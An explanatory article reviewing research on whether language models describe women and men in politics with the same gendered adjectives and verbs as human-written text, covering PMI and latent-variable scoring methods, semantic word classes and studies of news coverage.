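# Do language models describe women and men in politics the way human-written text does?

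## The pattern in question and what it would mean to reproduce it

Language models are computer programs that learn from human writing which words tend to go together. People use them to search, translate, summarise and draft text, including text about politicians. Researchers in Copenhagen, Cambridge and Zürich gave a range of models the names of about 250,000 politicians and collected the adjectives and verbs the models placed next to each name. In English, "blonde" and "divorced" appeared mostly next to women's names, while "Bolshevik" and "capitalist" appeared almost only next to men's.

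The scores in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) imply that "blonde" and "divorced" were each roughly fifty times as likely for a woman as for a man, and that "capitalist" was more than thirty times as likely for a man as for a woman. The models date from 2018 to 2020, which makes them old for this field.

Human writers show a similar split. News coverage and online comments tend to use more words about looks, clothing and family for women in politics, and more words about profession and belief for men. The models may have learned this pattern from people, but the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the two word lists match and which words they share.

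### Corpora, descriptors and models

A natural corpus is a large collection of text written by people, such as news stories, books or Reddit comments. Stańczak and colleagues modelled their analysis on *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, in which Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) analysed a natural corpus of 3.5 million digitised books, or about 11 billion words.

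A descriptor is an adjective or verb attached to a person in text, such as "brave" in "the brave minister" or "wept" in "the queen wept". Descriptors suit large-scale counting because software can find them by grammar. It parses each sentence, locates the noun and records the words that depend on it. In "she attacked her brilliant rival", it assigns "brilliant" to the rival rather than to "she".

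A masked language model is trained to fill in hidden words. During training, a program hides a word in a sentence, and the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole training text. Google released the best-known example, BERT, in 2018 and trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books. To test such models on politicians, Stańczak and colleagues supplied a name with a blank beside it and took the most probable adjectives and verbs for the blank, without having the models write sentences or asking them to assess anyone.

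A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text word by word. It starts as a base model, which only predicts the next word of existing text. Its makers then train it to follow instructions and meet their standards, first using examples of good answers and then, usually, pairs of answers with the better one marked. This later training uses much less text, but it can change the model's word choices considerably.

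### Why one would expect copying

The expectation that models will reproduce the pattern follows from how they are trained. Suppose "beautiful" makes up one in a thousand of the adjectives beside women's names in the training text and one in ten thousand of those beside men's. A model that gave the word the same probability in both places would make larger errors than necessary. A model makes the smallest average error when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, including the difference between women and men. This kind of training has no penalty for reproducing the slant.

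Evidence that this happens predates BERT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that ordinary text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". They used word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings end up close together. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post on an early draft of the paper, went further, arguing that AI trained on human language "will inevitably imbibe these biases as well". Stańczak (2023), whose doctoral thesis includes the politicians experiment, wrote more cautiously in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* that language models "may reflect and amplify" existing prejudices.

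The cautious wording is probably right, at least for individual words. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into text in another language and must often choose a masculine or feminine form. The training data leaned clearly towards masculine forms. Systems that simply copied the data would have given each term whichever gender was more frequent for that term, but none of them followed that rule closely. Translating speech is very different from choosing adjectives for politicians, so the result applies only loosely here.

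Still, the scarcity of text about some politicians is another reason to expect imperfect copying. Stańczak and colleagues assumed that the politicians' names appeared in the models' training text, since every politician on the list has a Wikipedia page in at least one of the languages they studied. For an obscure regional deputy, that page may be most of what the training text contained. A model with so little text about a person presumably draws on text about people with similar names, and so generalises about a group rather than copying what was written about the deputy.

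### Direction, category and size

Saying that a model "reproduces" a human pattern can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest kind of match is in direction, where a word leans towards the same gender in the model's output as in human text. "Blonde", "unmarried" and "hysterical" lean towards women both in the books that Hoyle and colleagues analysed and in the masked models' output. "Maternal" leans towards women politicians in the models' output, but in the books it is among the adjectives typical of men. The phrase "maternal uncle" is very likely the reason, since "uncle" is on the list of nouns the team counted. So even a mismatch in direction can come from a quirk of phrasing and have nothing to do with attitudes.

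A match in category means that a model uses the same kinds of words as human writers, such as words about looks for women and belief for men, even if no individual word matches. If newspapers call women ministers "elegant" and a model calls them "blonde", both are focusing on appearance. To test for this, researchers sort descriptors into broad classes of meaning, such as body, feeling or mind, and compare how often each class is used for women and for men. Hoyle and colleagues found that adjectives for women in books were more often about their bodies and emotions than adjectives for men.

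The comparison is weaker for men. Typical praise for men in the books concerned conduct ("faithful", "brave", "honorable"), whereas many of the masked models' words for male politicians concerned political belief, such as "bolshevik". This difference may reflect who the texts were about. The men in the book study were husbands, kings, waiters and wizards, and authors had little reason to describe most of them by their political beliefs.

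The most demanding standard is a match in size, which means that the gender gap in the model's output is as large as the gap in the source text. Both teams used closely related statistical models to estimate how far each gender shifts a word from its usual frequency. For "beautiful" as praise of women, the results were 3.4 in the books and 3.2 in the language models. This similarity is very weak evidence of a match because the language models were not trained on those books, the people described were different, and one team counted every occurrence in print while the other kept only the twenty most probable adjectives and verbs for each name.

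To properly compare the size of a bias in a model's output with its size in human-written text, researchers need the model's own training text and a way of counting that works on both. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, for occupations rather than politicians. They used OLMo 7B, whose developers had published everything it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 documents from the training text and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. They then had the model write more than three million short passages from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted the gendered words in those.

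Their measure runs from 0, for an even split between women and men, to 0.5, for a subject mentioned with one gender only. The training text averaged 0.25, with most occupations leaning towards men. The base model leaned the same way but somewhat more strongly, averaging 0.35. A gender difference that is larger in a model's output than in its training text is called amplification.

The versions with further training behaved differently. One, trained on sample answers, had an average imbalance of 0.21. Another, trained on both sample and ranked answers, averaged 0.25, the same as the training text. These averages measure the size of the imbalance but not its direction, and this version did not reproduce the text's pattern because it over-represented women in most occupations. In healthcare support, the training text was almost balanced (0.01) and the model was heavily lopsided (0.37), while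 in protective services such as policing, the text was lopsided (0.29) and the model was balanced.

Other studies disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate the gendered patterns found in people. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, compared English news stories written by people with comparable stories from six models, and found that all but one of the models magnified the sexist bias of the human versions. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) found roughly the reverse in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. Human readers associated 53% of physical attributes, such as a defined jawline, significantly more with one gender than with the others. Models partly reproduced these associations, but their ratings fell within a narrower range. The tasks differ enough that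 both results may be right.

Most published comparisons show that a word or a class of words leans the same way in both kinds of text, but they don't compare the size of the lean. This includes the politicians experiment, which compared ranked word lists and classes of meaning with earlier findings on natural corpora. One obstacle is limited access to training data. Thaler and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial models restrict this access, and that little research has traced a model's bias back to its training data.

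### Facts, stereotypes and "divorced"

Some gender differences in language come from facts about women and men. Hoyle and colleagues call the gendered use of "pregnant" benign because women bear children. They contrast it with "brilliant", which earlier research found was used less often to describe female professors than male ones. Stańczak and colleagues draw a similar distinction for politicians. They count any association between a word and a gender as bias in the statistical sense, but add that such bias need not be harmful. A link between women and "pregnant" is to be expected, whereas a link between women and "fragile" might do harm.

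In the masked models' output, "pregnant" and "divorced" were each roughly fifty times as likely for women as for men, and "fragile" was about forty times as likely. "Pregnant" reflects biology and "fragile" reflects a stereotype, but telling them apart takes human judgement because the scores don't capture the difference.

"Divorced" is a harder case because men divorce too, so biology does not explain the gap. The gap could be partly factual if the women on the list had divorced more often than the men, but checking that would take marital records, which the experiment did not have. Even a real difference in divorce rates would not translate directly into a difference in words, because how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it occurs. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives the example that people mention heads more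 often than kidneys, although kidneys are no rarer. Writers also tend to remark on what surprises them. In Hoyle and colleagues' corpus of books, for example, "effeminate" describes only men, although people rate the word as highly feminine.

On another view, the divorce rate hardly matters, because even a true statement can be biased. One definition of gender bias in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), which concerns news articles, covers attention to looks or family status that distracts from a person's competence or actions, when such attention "would be unlikely for another gender in the same role". Isabelle Augenstein, one of the researchers on the politicians experiment, takes a similar position in the University of Copenhagen's *Our computers are sexist towards male and female politicians*, where she objects to a society that describes men by their actions and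 women by their looks and family lives.

If bias means error, we need marital records to judge whether the use of "divorced" is biased, but we don't need them if bias means misplaced attention. The second definition seems to fit political coverage better, because the usual complaint there is about what writers choose to mention. Awkwardly, it also implies that the use of "pregnant" may be biased. Biology explains why the word is applied to women, but not why a text about a finance minister should mention pregnancy.

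### The short answer

Language models from 2018 to 2020 partly match human-written text in how they describe women and men in politics. Many of their words for women politicians lean the same way and fall into the same categories, above all looks and family. The evidence for men is more mixed, and nobody has shown that the gaps between women and men are the same size in the models as in human-written text.

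There is little direct evidence about current chat models. Earlier text-writing systems showed the familiar slant. For example, stories by GPT-3, a 2020 model, associated women with family, emotions and appearance and men with politics, war and sports, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). Among newer models, *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found warmer, more communal language for women and more direct language for men, with a wider gap in GPT-5 than in the older GPT-4.1, but it was not about politicians.

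Research on recent models and politicians has mostly measured things other than how the models describe women and men. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could identify the gender of members of the European Parliament and predict their votes, and found that the models often misidentified women as men. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) comes closest to the comparison needed here, because it compares biographies of US politicians in the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia with the Wikipedia versions. However, it measures how far left or right each text places its subject and does not count the adjectives used for women and men.

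## How words are scored by gender

In the English part of the politicians experiment, men outnumber women by more than four to one. A word with no gender lean would therefore appear mostly next to men's names, and a plain count would make it look masculine. To correct for this, researchers compare how often a word appears with a gender to how often it would by chance.

### Pointwise mutual information

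The usual score is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a gender g:

PMI(w, g) = log [ p(w | g) / p(w) ]

The term p(w) is the word's share of all descriptors in the data, and p(w | g) is its share of the descriptors attached to people of gender g. If the two shares are equal, their ratio is 1 and the score is 0. A positive score means the word is more common for that gender than for people in general, and a negative score means it is rarer.

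An equal form of the same score is often easier to work with:

PMI(w, g) = log [ p(g | w) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | w) is the share of the word's uses that describe politicians of gender g. The base rate, p(g), equals the share of politicians of that gender if every politician receives the same number of words.

The English list of politicians in Stańczak and colleagues contains 206,493 men (82.2%) and 44,703 women (17.8%). As an invented example, suppose a model produces "divorced" 50 times, 40 of them for women. Dividing women's share of the uses, 0.80, by their share of the politicians, 0.178, gives 4.49, and the natural logarithm of that, 1.50, is the score for women. For men, 0.20 divided by 0.822 is 0.24, and the score is -1.41.

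The first form gives the same answer. If there were 1,000 politicians with 20 words each, 3,560 of the 20,000 words would describe women. "Divorced" would make up 1.12% of those 3,560 and 0.25% of all 20,000, a ratio of 4.49.

### Why men's scores look so small

A word's PMI for a gender is highest when the word is used only for that gender, and this maximum depends on the gender's base rate. With 17.8% women, the maximum is ln(1/0.178), or 1.73, for women and ln(1/0.822), or 0.20, for men. PMI has no minimum, because a word's score for a gender falls without limit as the share of its uses for that gender approaches zero.

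| Share of the word's uses that go to women | PMI for women | PMI for men |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.73 | no lower limit |
| 80% | 1.50 | -1.41 |
| 50% | 1.03 | -0.50 |
| 17.8% (the base rate) | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | -1.27 | 0.14 |
| 1% | -2.88 | 0.19 |
| 0% | no lower limit | 0.20 |

Scores for women and men cannot be compared directly, because the highest possible score is much larger for women. In the published results, "blonde" scores 1.7 for women and "capitalist" scores 0.2 for men, and both are about as high as a score can go for that gender. Even a word that scores 0.14 for men is used for a man 95 times out of 100. This difference in scale accounts for much of the apparent contrast between a strongly marked vocabulary for women and hardly any for men.

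One remedy is to subtract one score from the other. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that the base rate then drops out:

PMI(w, women) - PMI(w, men) = log [ p(w | women) / p(w | men) ]

In the toy example the difference is 2.92. Undoing the logarithm gives 18.5, so "divorced" is 18.5 times as likely for a woman as for a man. The multiples in the previous section, such as fifty for "blonde", come from the same calculation. Valentini and colleagues applied this measure to English Wikipedia and found "nurse" 3.7 times as likely near words for women as near words for men. The measure correlated with the real share of women in various US occupations about as well as scores based on word embeddings did (0.69 against 0.71), and it is much easier to interpret.

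The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the word's counts for women and men, as long as the word is a small part of each gender's descriptors. With counts of 40 and 10, the 95% interval for "divorced" runs from about 9 to about 37 times as likely. For a word counted only three times for each gender, the interval extends by a factor of about five in either direction. These intervals may be too narrow for model output, because the formula treats every count as independent, and a model may well give the same word to many politicians who share a surname.

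*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), a study of messages that current language models write for particular audiences, uses a similar measure, the odds ratio, which divides a word's odds of appearing in one set of texts by its odds in another. It adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a word is missing from one set. In its worked example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 words in one set and 10 of 600 in the other. The formula gives about 2.9 (the paper prints 2.47, apparently by mistake), close to the ratio of the word's frequencies, which is 3. The two measures give nearly the same result for rare words.

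### Counting politicians instead of mentions

Another weakness of ordinary PMI is that a word associated with one famous politician can look like a word associated with that politician's whole gender. This can happen with data from real conversation, where a few politicians get most of the attention. In *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022) collected about 10 million Reddit comments, and Donald Trump alone appeared in 3.2 million of them.

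Ranking words by ordinary PMI put "Somalian" and "Cherokee" third and fourth on the list of women's words. Neither has anything to do with gender. Commenters used "Somalian" about Ilhan Omar, a US representative born in Somalia, and "Cherokee" about Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose claims to Cherokee heritage had drawn criticism. "Jamaican" was also in the top ten.

Their solution, entity-based PMI, counts politicians rather than mentions:

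PMIe(w, g) = ln [ e(w, g) × E / ( e(w) × e(g) ) ]

In this formula, e(w, g) is the number of politicians of gender g who were described with the word w at least once, e(w) is the number of politicians of either gender who were, e(g) is the number of politicians of gender g, and E is the total number of politicians. Marjanovic and colleagues adapted the formula from a measure that counts the documents containing a pair of words, replacing documents with politicians.

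Suppose commenters call Omar "Somalian" 1,000 times and use the word once each for two other women and four men. Women account for 1,002 of the 1,006 uses if every mention counts, but only three of seven if each politician counts once. Three in seven is still above women's share of the politicians, but far too low to put the word near the top of the list.

In the real data, the ethnic terms disappeared from the women's top ten. The first five words were now "chairwoman", "pantsuit", "matriarch", "facelift" and "menopausal". "Pantsuit" can appear because the Reddit team counted nouns as descriptors. The researchers also dropped any word with a count below three for either gender, since PMI tends to exaggerate how strongly rare words are associated with one gender.

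The ceiling still limits men's scores. The top word for men, "bloke", scored only 0.17, and Marjanovic and colleagues suggest that men's scores are so low because men outnumber women. About 81% of the politicians in their data were men. If the same share held for the politicians with recorded descriptors, roughly 96% of those called "bloke" were men, but only about 78% of those called "chairwoman" were women, even though "chairwoman" scored 1.42.

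Entity-based PMI ignores how many times a word is used about the same person. An insult that commenters used against one woman ten thousand times counts the same as an insult they used against her once. The score is therefore a good measure of how widely a word applies to women in politics, but a poor measure of how often a reader will come across it.

The scoring method also can't correct for differences between the women and men who enter politics. "Turkish" stayed in the top ten words for men, which the researchers link to the gender gap in Turkish politics. If they are right, the word's score reflects who holds office in Turkey rather than how commenters describe politicians.

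In the experiment on language models, the model produces the same number of words for every name, so a president adds no more to the English data than a backbencher. This largely avoids the problem of volume, though fame can still affect which words the model produces.

### A model with room for praise and criticism

PMI does not distinguish compliments from insults, and it is unreliable for rare words. A word that appears only twice, both times describing women, gets the maximum score of 1.73. Because women make up 17.8% of the data, about one in thirty words that appear twice would get this score by chance, and a large vocabulary contains many words this rare.

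In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, the book study from the previous section, Hoyle and colleagues built a statistical model to deal with both problems. The model analyses word counts and is unrelated to BERT or ChatGPT.

Every descriptor starts with a background value, which stands for how common it is in general. The model then adds a deviation, which depends on the noun the word describes. The probability of the word is proportional to the exponential of the sum:

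p(word | sentiment, noun) ∝ exp

A deviation of 0 leaves the word at its usual frequency. A deviation of 2 multiplies the word's weight by e², or about 7.4. The model then rescales all the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The deviation has separate parts for the noun's basic form, its gender and its number. "Stewardesses", for example, counts as "steward" plus female plus plural. This separates what is typical of stewards from what is typical of women. The researchers rank words by the gender part alone, which is the deviation score.

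The model also accounts for sentiment by treating each use of a word as positive, negative or neutral and learning a separate deviation for each. No one had labelled the books for sentiment, so sentiment is a latent, or hidden, variable. Fitting the model means adding up the probabilities over all three sentiments and searching for the values that best explain the word counts.

Without a constraint, such a model could use its three hidden categories for any distinction, such as old and new words. A sentiment lexicon, which is a dictionary that records how positive, negative and neutral each word is, prevents this. Hoyle and colleagues used one that merges several smaller lexicons and also reflects how certain each rating is. Training adds a penalty when the model's estimate of a word's sentiment differs from the lexicon's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure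 of how far one probability distribution is from another.

A second penalty, called a sparsity penalty, is proportional to the total size of all the deviations. A deviation has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so words with little evidence of a lean tend to get a deviation of exactly zero. This penalty is the model's main safeguard against chance patterns in rare words.

The strength of each penalty is a matter of judgement. Hoyle and colleagues tried five settings for sparsity and eight for sentiment, and reported averages over the combinations. Averaging prevents anyone from picking the setting with the most striking word list, but it also mixes settings where the lexicon barely matters with settings where it dominates.

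### How the model relates to PMI

Hoyle and colleagues proved that their model is an extension of PMI. If one removes the hidden sentiment, both penalties and every feature of the noun except gender, the model has enough freedom to match the observed frequencies exactly. Write m for a word's background value and η for its deviation for gender g. The word's frequency for that gender is then exp(m + η)/Z, where Z is the rescaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its general frequency is exp(m). Putting these into the definition of PMI gives:

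PMI(w, g) = log [ exp(m + η) / Z ] - log [ exp(m) ] = η - log Z

The background term cancels in the PMI, leaving a word's deviation minus log Z. Z is the same for every word within a gender, so ranking a gender's words by deviation gives the same order as ranking them by PMI.

The proof applies only to the order of words within one gender in the simplified model. Z can differ between women and men, and the full model adds the penalties and the split by sentiment, so deviation scores are on a different scale from PMI. In the politicians experiment, "beautiful" has a deviation score of 3.2 for women but a PMI of 1.5, and a PMI of 3.2 would be impossible with that base rate.

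### From books to language models

Politicians' names are not on the list of gendered nouns that Hoyle and colleagues used, so Stańczak and colleagues took each politician's gender from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Gender was then the only feature in the model, because names have no plural form and no base word, such as "steward" for "stewardess".

The study also replaced counts from books with the output of language models. In the 2021 preprint, each word is weighted by the probability the model gave it for that name, so more probable words count for more.

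Working in seven languages required further changes. French uses "beau" for men and "belle" for women, so scoring the raw forms would show a perfect gender split that reflects only grammar. The researchers therefore reduced every word to its dictionary form. They also built sentiment lexicons for the six languages other than English by merging existing ones. When tested on whole texts, the French lexicon scored 72.8 out of 100 on a common measure of accuracy, against 97.4 for the best system trained specifically for the task. The Spanish lexicon scored only 54.8, though this was slightly higher than the trained system's score. The team regards these results as a lower bound because the study uses the sentiment of single words, not whole texts. Even so, claims about sentiment seem more reliable in English than in most of the other languages.

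The model for sentiment compares only women and men. The English data contain 66 politicians of other genders, too few to support it.

Moving away from books also made it harder to identify adjectives and verbs, because a word that fills a blank next to a name has no full sentence around it for a parser to analyze. The researchers instead kept any word marked as an adjective or verb anywhere in a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, which let some odd words through. Their list of the most female-leaning adjectives in English includes "agriculture", "couple" and "women".

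The lack of a surrounding sentence also affects sentiment. "Pregnant" can be praise, criticism or a plain fact depending on its context. Without that context, its sentiment comes almost entirely from the lexicon, so its place on the list of positive adjectives for women doesn't show that a model praised anyone.

### Sorting words into classes of meaning

It is easy to read too much into a ranked list, because anyone can find a pattern by picking the right ten words. To test for patterns more formally, both teams sorted the words into broad classes of meaning called supersenses, with 15 classes for verbs and 13 for adjectives. The adjective classes, taken from *Augmenting English Adjective Senses with Supersenses* (Tsvetkov, Schneider and colleagues, 2014), are body, feeling, mind, behaviour, social, perception, spatial, temporal, motion, substance, weather, quantity and miscellaneous.

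These labels are fairly unreliable. Tsvetkov and colleagues trained a program on 1,473 labelled adjectives and tested it on 127 others. Its top choice was right 54% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing, and the right class was among its top four choices 91% of the time. Two researchers who labelled groups of synonyms by hand agreed on only 55% of them. The feeling and behaviour classes are especially easy to confuse, as with "calm" or "mad". Hoyle and colleagues reduced the problem by letting a word belong partly to several classes.

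The researchers took the words with the largest deviations for each gender. Hoyle and colleagues used the top 200 for each sentiment, and Stańczak and colleagues used the top 100. Both teams then calculated the share of each list that fell into a class such as body, and tested whether the difference between women and men could be due to chance.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one measured between the women's and men's words. A program pools the words, splits them at random into two new lists and measures the difference again, repeating this many times. If 1% of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

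If the tests on the 13 classes were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be nearly one in two. The politicians experiment therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Only differences with a p-value below about 0.004 (0.05/13) count as significant. The correction covers the 13 classes, but the team also compared words separately by sentiment and by language model, which further raises the risk of false positives. A result that appears in only one model is therefore less trustworthy than one that recurs across several.

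A threshold this strict also misses real differences. Suppose 20 of the top 100 words for women and 10 of the top 100 for men were about the body, with each word in a single class. About 7% of shuffles would produce a gap at least that large, so it would not count as significant. The women's list would need about 27 such words. Valentini and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem because they shuffled lists of only eight gendered words each. Their permutation test found a significant lean for just two occupations, while a test based on the odds ratio found one for most of them.

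### What the classes leave out

The 13 adjective classes fit only part of the pattern in human-written text. Words about looks belong to the body class, but Tsvetkov and colleagues also give "female" as an example of a body word, and it is naturally among the top adjectives for women.

Political belief has no class of its own. The social class covers politics along with religion, ethnicity, nationality, region and social standing, so "Bolshevik" would presumably share it with "Asian", "rural" and "affluent". If men's words were more social than women's, the test couldn't show whether the cause was ideology or nationality. Profession has no class either, so this method can't test the men's half of the pattern. Family also lacks a class, which leaves no natural place for "divorced" or "maternal".

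The Reddit team avoided this gap by having two volunteers sort the words by hand into eight categories: profession, belief, attribute, body, family, clothing, label (for name-calling) and other. The team had hoped to use existing lexicons, including the supersenses, but these covered only 32.5% of its top words. On a sample of 50 words, the volunteers' agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the researchers describe as substantial. Sorting a few hundred words by hand takes little work, and the same categories would work on the English words that language models produce for politicians.

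## How news describes women and men in politics

Many studies have found that journalists pay more attention to the looks and families of women politicians than to those of men. There is far less evidence that news coverage uses more words about political belief when describing men, and several studies suggest that it uses more words about profession when describing women.

Most of this evidence comes from content analysis, in which researchers decide in advance what to look for, such as remarks about clothing, and count it in a set of news stories. In *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage*, Van der Pas and Aaldering (2020) combined 90 such studies, covering more than 25,000 politicians and 750,000 stories. The studies came from 75 publications, some of which covered several groups of politicians or types of media that the researchers counted as separate studies. They searched two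 large academic databases and the first 300 Google Scholar results, and followed up references and tips from colleagues. They included studies in English that compared women with men in newspapers or on television. They also included conference papers, because journals may prefer studies that find a difference.

The United States and Canada account for 60 of the 90 studies, and 73 looked only at election campaigns. The evidence is therefore strongest for North American candidates, whereas the politicians experiment tested language models in seven languages. Campaign studies may also miss differences that appear at other times. In Dutch national newspapers from 2006 to 2012, men got more coverage of their leadership qualities than women did, but only outside election campaigns.

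### The amount of coverage

To compare how much attention women and men get, Van der Pas and Aaldering calculated the average woman's and the average man's shares of their combined coverage in each study. Across 70 studies, the woman's share was 3.6 percentage points smaller than the man's, or about 48% against 52%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.8 points in men's favour to 1.5 points in women's, so the true gap could be zero.

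The average gap differed sharply between electoral systems. In countries where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, such as the United States, Canada and Britain, the gap was close to zero. Under proportional representation, where parties win seats in line with their share of the vote, it was 17 points. That is roughly five stories about the average woman for every seven about the average man.

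Researchers had expected the opposite because they thought gender would matter more when voters choose a person rather than a party. One possible explanation is that politicians in party-centred systems divide up the work and more of the men deal with the press. However, all the studies of proportional systems come from Europe, so something else about European politics could also be the cause.

Another theory is that journalists, most of whom are men, prefer to write about politicians of their own gender. *Do Women Write More About Women*, by Andrich, Bachl and Domahidi, tested this on more than 500,000 US articles by 2,315 journalists. The effect of a journalist's gender was small, according to *New study finds long-term gender gaps in political journalism* (2025), a summary of the work by the German university TU Ilmenau.

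When news covers women in politics less than it covers men, a model has less text about women to learn from, though this gap doesn't distort PMI scores.

### Looks, family and electoral chances

Van der Pas and Aaldering did not calculate an average gap for the content of coverage. Instead, they counted how many studies found a difference in each direction. The appendix to an earlier version by Van der Pas and Aaldering, which covered 86 studies, lists the publications behind each result:

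| Aspect of coverage | More for women | No difference | More for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| Family life | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Mention of the politician's gender | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Professional background | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Amount about personality | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Amount about policy issues | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Favourable view of electoral chances | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Direct quotes | 1 | 4 | 8 |
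| Positive tone | 7 | 5 | 9 |

A publication that reported different results for different samples can appear in more than one column.

The evidence is most consistent on looks, where 19 of 27 results showed more attention to women's appearance. But only six of those 19 were statistically significant throughout. Three were significant in part, and the significance of the other ten is unknown. Fifteen results showed more coverage of family life for women, and eight of those were significant.

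Counting results in this way also doesn't measure how large the differences are. A study that found mentions of looks in 4% of stories about women and 3% of stories about men would count the same as one that found 40% and 3%.

Many of the studies are about the same few women. Three publications examined Elizabeth Dole's bid for the Republican presidential nomination. Two found more coverage of her appearance than of the men's, and the third found less. "Migraines, marriage, and mascara", Bystrom and Dimitrova's study of Michele Bachmann's 2012 presidential campaign, is among those that found no difference in coverage of either looks or family.

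News research offers only indirect evidence that a word like "divorced" is associated with women in politics. Van der Pas and Aaldering grouped marital status with children in a single family category and did not report a separate result for it, so a story about a minister's divorce counts as the same kind of coverage as one about a minister's three sons. Their findings make it plausible that journalists mention women's marriages more often than men's, but they don't show whether "divorced" is more typical of women than "married" is.

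Journalists tended to judge men's chances of winning more favorably, and they quoted men more often. Of the 35 studies in the published version, 23 found no difference between women and men in the amount of coverage of polls and campaign tactics.

Van der Pas and Aaldering found only weak evidence that journalists describe politicians in line with gender stereotypes. In some studies, news coverage linked women to subjects such as education and health and to traits such as compassion, and men to foreign policy and toughness. Others found no such difference, possibly because many of the samples were too small to detect a modest one.

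News can also exaggerate behaviour that breaks a stereotype. Gidengil and Everitt studied reports on Canadian leaders' debates and found that journalists described women in more aggressive terms than men and overemphasised the women's combative behaviour. Few others have tested this, but it matters for research that scores verbs. If reporters write that a woman "attacked" where they would write that a man "replied", the woman's verbs may be scored as masculine even though the reporters' choice of words depends on gender.

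### Traits in five million stories

To learn which traits the news linked to politicians, researchers trained word embeddings on 5,038,916 US news stories from 2010 to 2020. The stories came from 29 newspapers, magazines, websites and broadcasters. The researchers started with 1,095 members of Congress or the cabinet and dropped those whom the news mentioned fewer than ten times a year, which left 1,081.

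A program replaced every version of each politician's name with a single label, so that "President Trump" and "Donald J. Trump" counted as the same person. For each year, it then computed a separate list of numbers for each label and each ordinary word, based on the words that appeared nearby.

The researchers sorted adjectives into ten groups of traits. Six groups covered feminine and masculine traits of personality, thinking and physique, and the other four covered leadership, competence, integrity and empathy. They took the adjectives from earlier research on stereotypes and added words that native English speakers had judged interchangeable with them.

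To score a politician on a group of adjectives, the researchers averaged the adjectives' lists of numbers and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the result pointed in the same direction as the politician's own list. Scores in the study run from -100 to 100, and 0 means no association. A group's score can hide large differences between its words. In 2020, Joe Biden scored 9 with the leadership group, but 33.2 with "forceful", 3.2 with "inspirational" and -9.4 with "active".

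Most of the gender gaps were small. The news linked women more strongly to feminine physical traits, and men more strongly to integrity and to masculine physical, personality and thinking traits. Over the 11 years, the gaps in feminine physical traits, masculine personality and leadership narrowed, while those in integrity and in masculine physical and thinking traits stayed about the same. Coverage of women and men did not differ meaningfully in feminine personality, feminine thinking, competence or empathy.

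The result on looks fits the hand-counted studies. It has an advantage over many of them because each politician supplied one score per group per year, so a few famous women could not dominate the average. The Reddit team's entity-based PMI limits the influence of famous politicians in a similar way. TU Ilmenau's *New publication on gender stereotypes in IJOC* (2023) reports a similar emphasis on women's appearance in a study of 13.9 million Facebook comments on US candidates.

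The result on integrity is harder to interpret because the program could not tell whether a journalist was praising a politician's honesty or questioning it, although it did treat "not honest" as a separate term from "honest". The researchers suspect that questions about men's honesty explain the gap, because voters tend to see women candidates as more honest. This limitation matters less for looks, since the complaint is that journalists mention them at all.

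Cosine similarity also can't show how much more often journalists use a word for women. It reflects all the words that appear around a name, so two politicians can have similar scores even if reporters rarely apply the adjectives to either of them.

### Warmth, competence and tone

In *Mayor Pete is Smart and Elizabeth Warren is Unlikable*, Conroy, Cassese and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to the book study's. They collected 34,530 articles about the contest for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, published between January 2019 and January 2020. They used software to link the adjectives to candidates, including those mentioned only as "he" or "she".

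The team then checked the pairings by hand and discarded a quarter of them as irrelevant or wrong. Similar errors probably affect much larger studies, where nobody can check every pairing.

Of the 4,735 remaining uses of adjectives about warmth or competence, 70.5% concerned competence. Warmth made up a slightly larger share for women than for men. The clearer difference was that journalists wrote more positively about women's competence than men's, but more negatively about women's warmth. About 77% of the competence words for women were positive, compared with 64% for men, and 54% of the warmth words for women were negative, compared with 43% for men.

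Of the competence words used to describe women of colour, 31% were negative, compared with 19% for white women. Conroy and colleagues found no comparable disadvantage for men of colour relative to white men.

These percentages count mentions, not politicians, and the sample included only six women. A few frequently mentioned politicians could account for much of the result, just as Omar and Warren shaped the ordinary PMI scores on Reddit.

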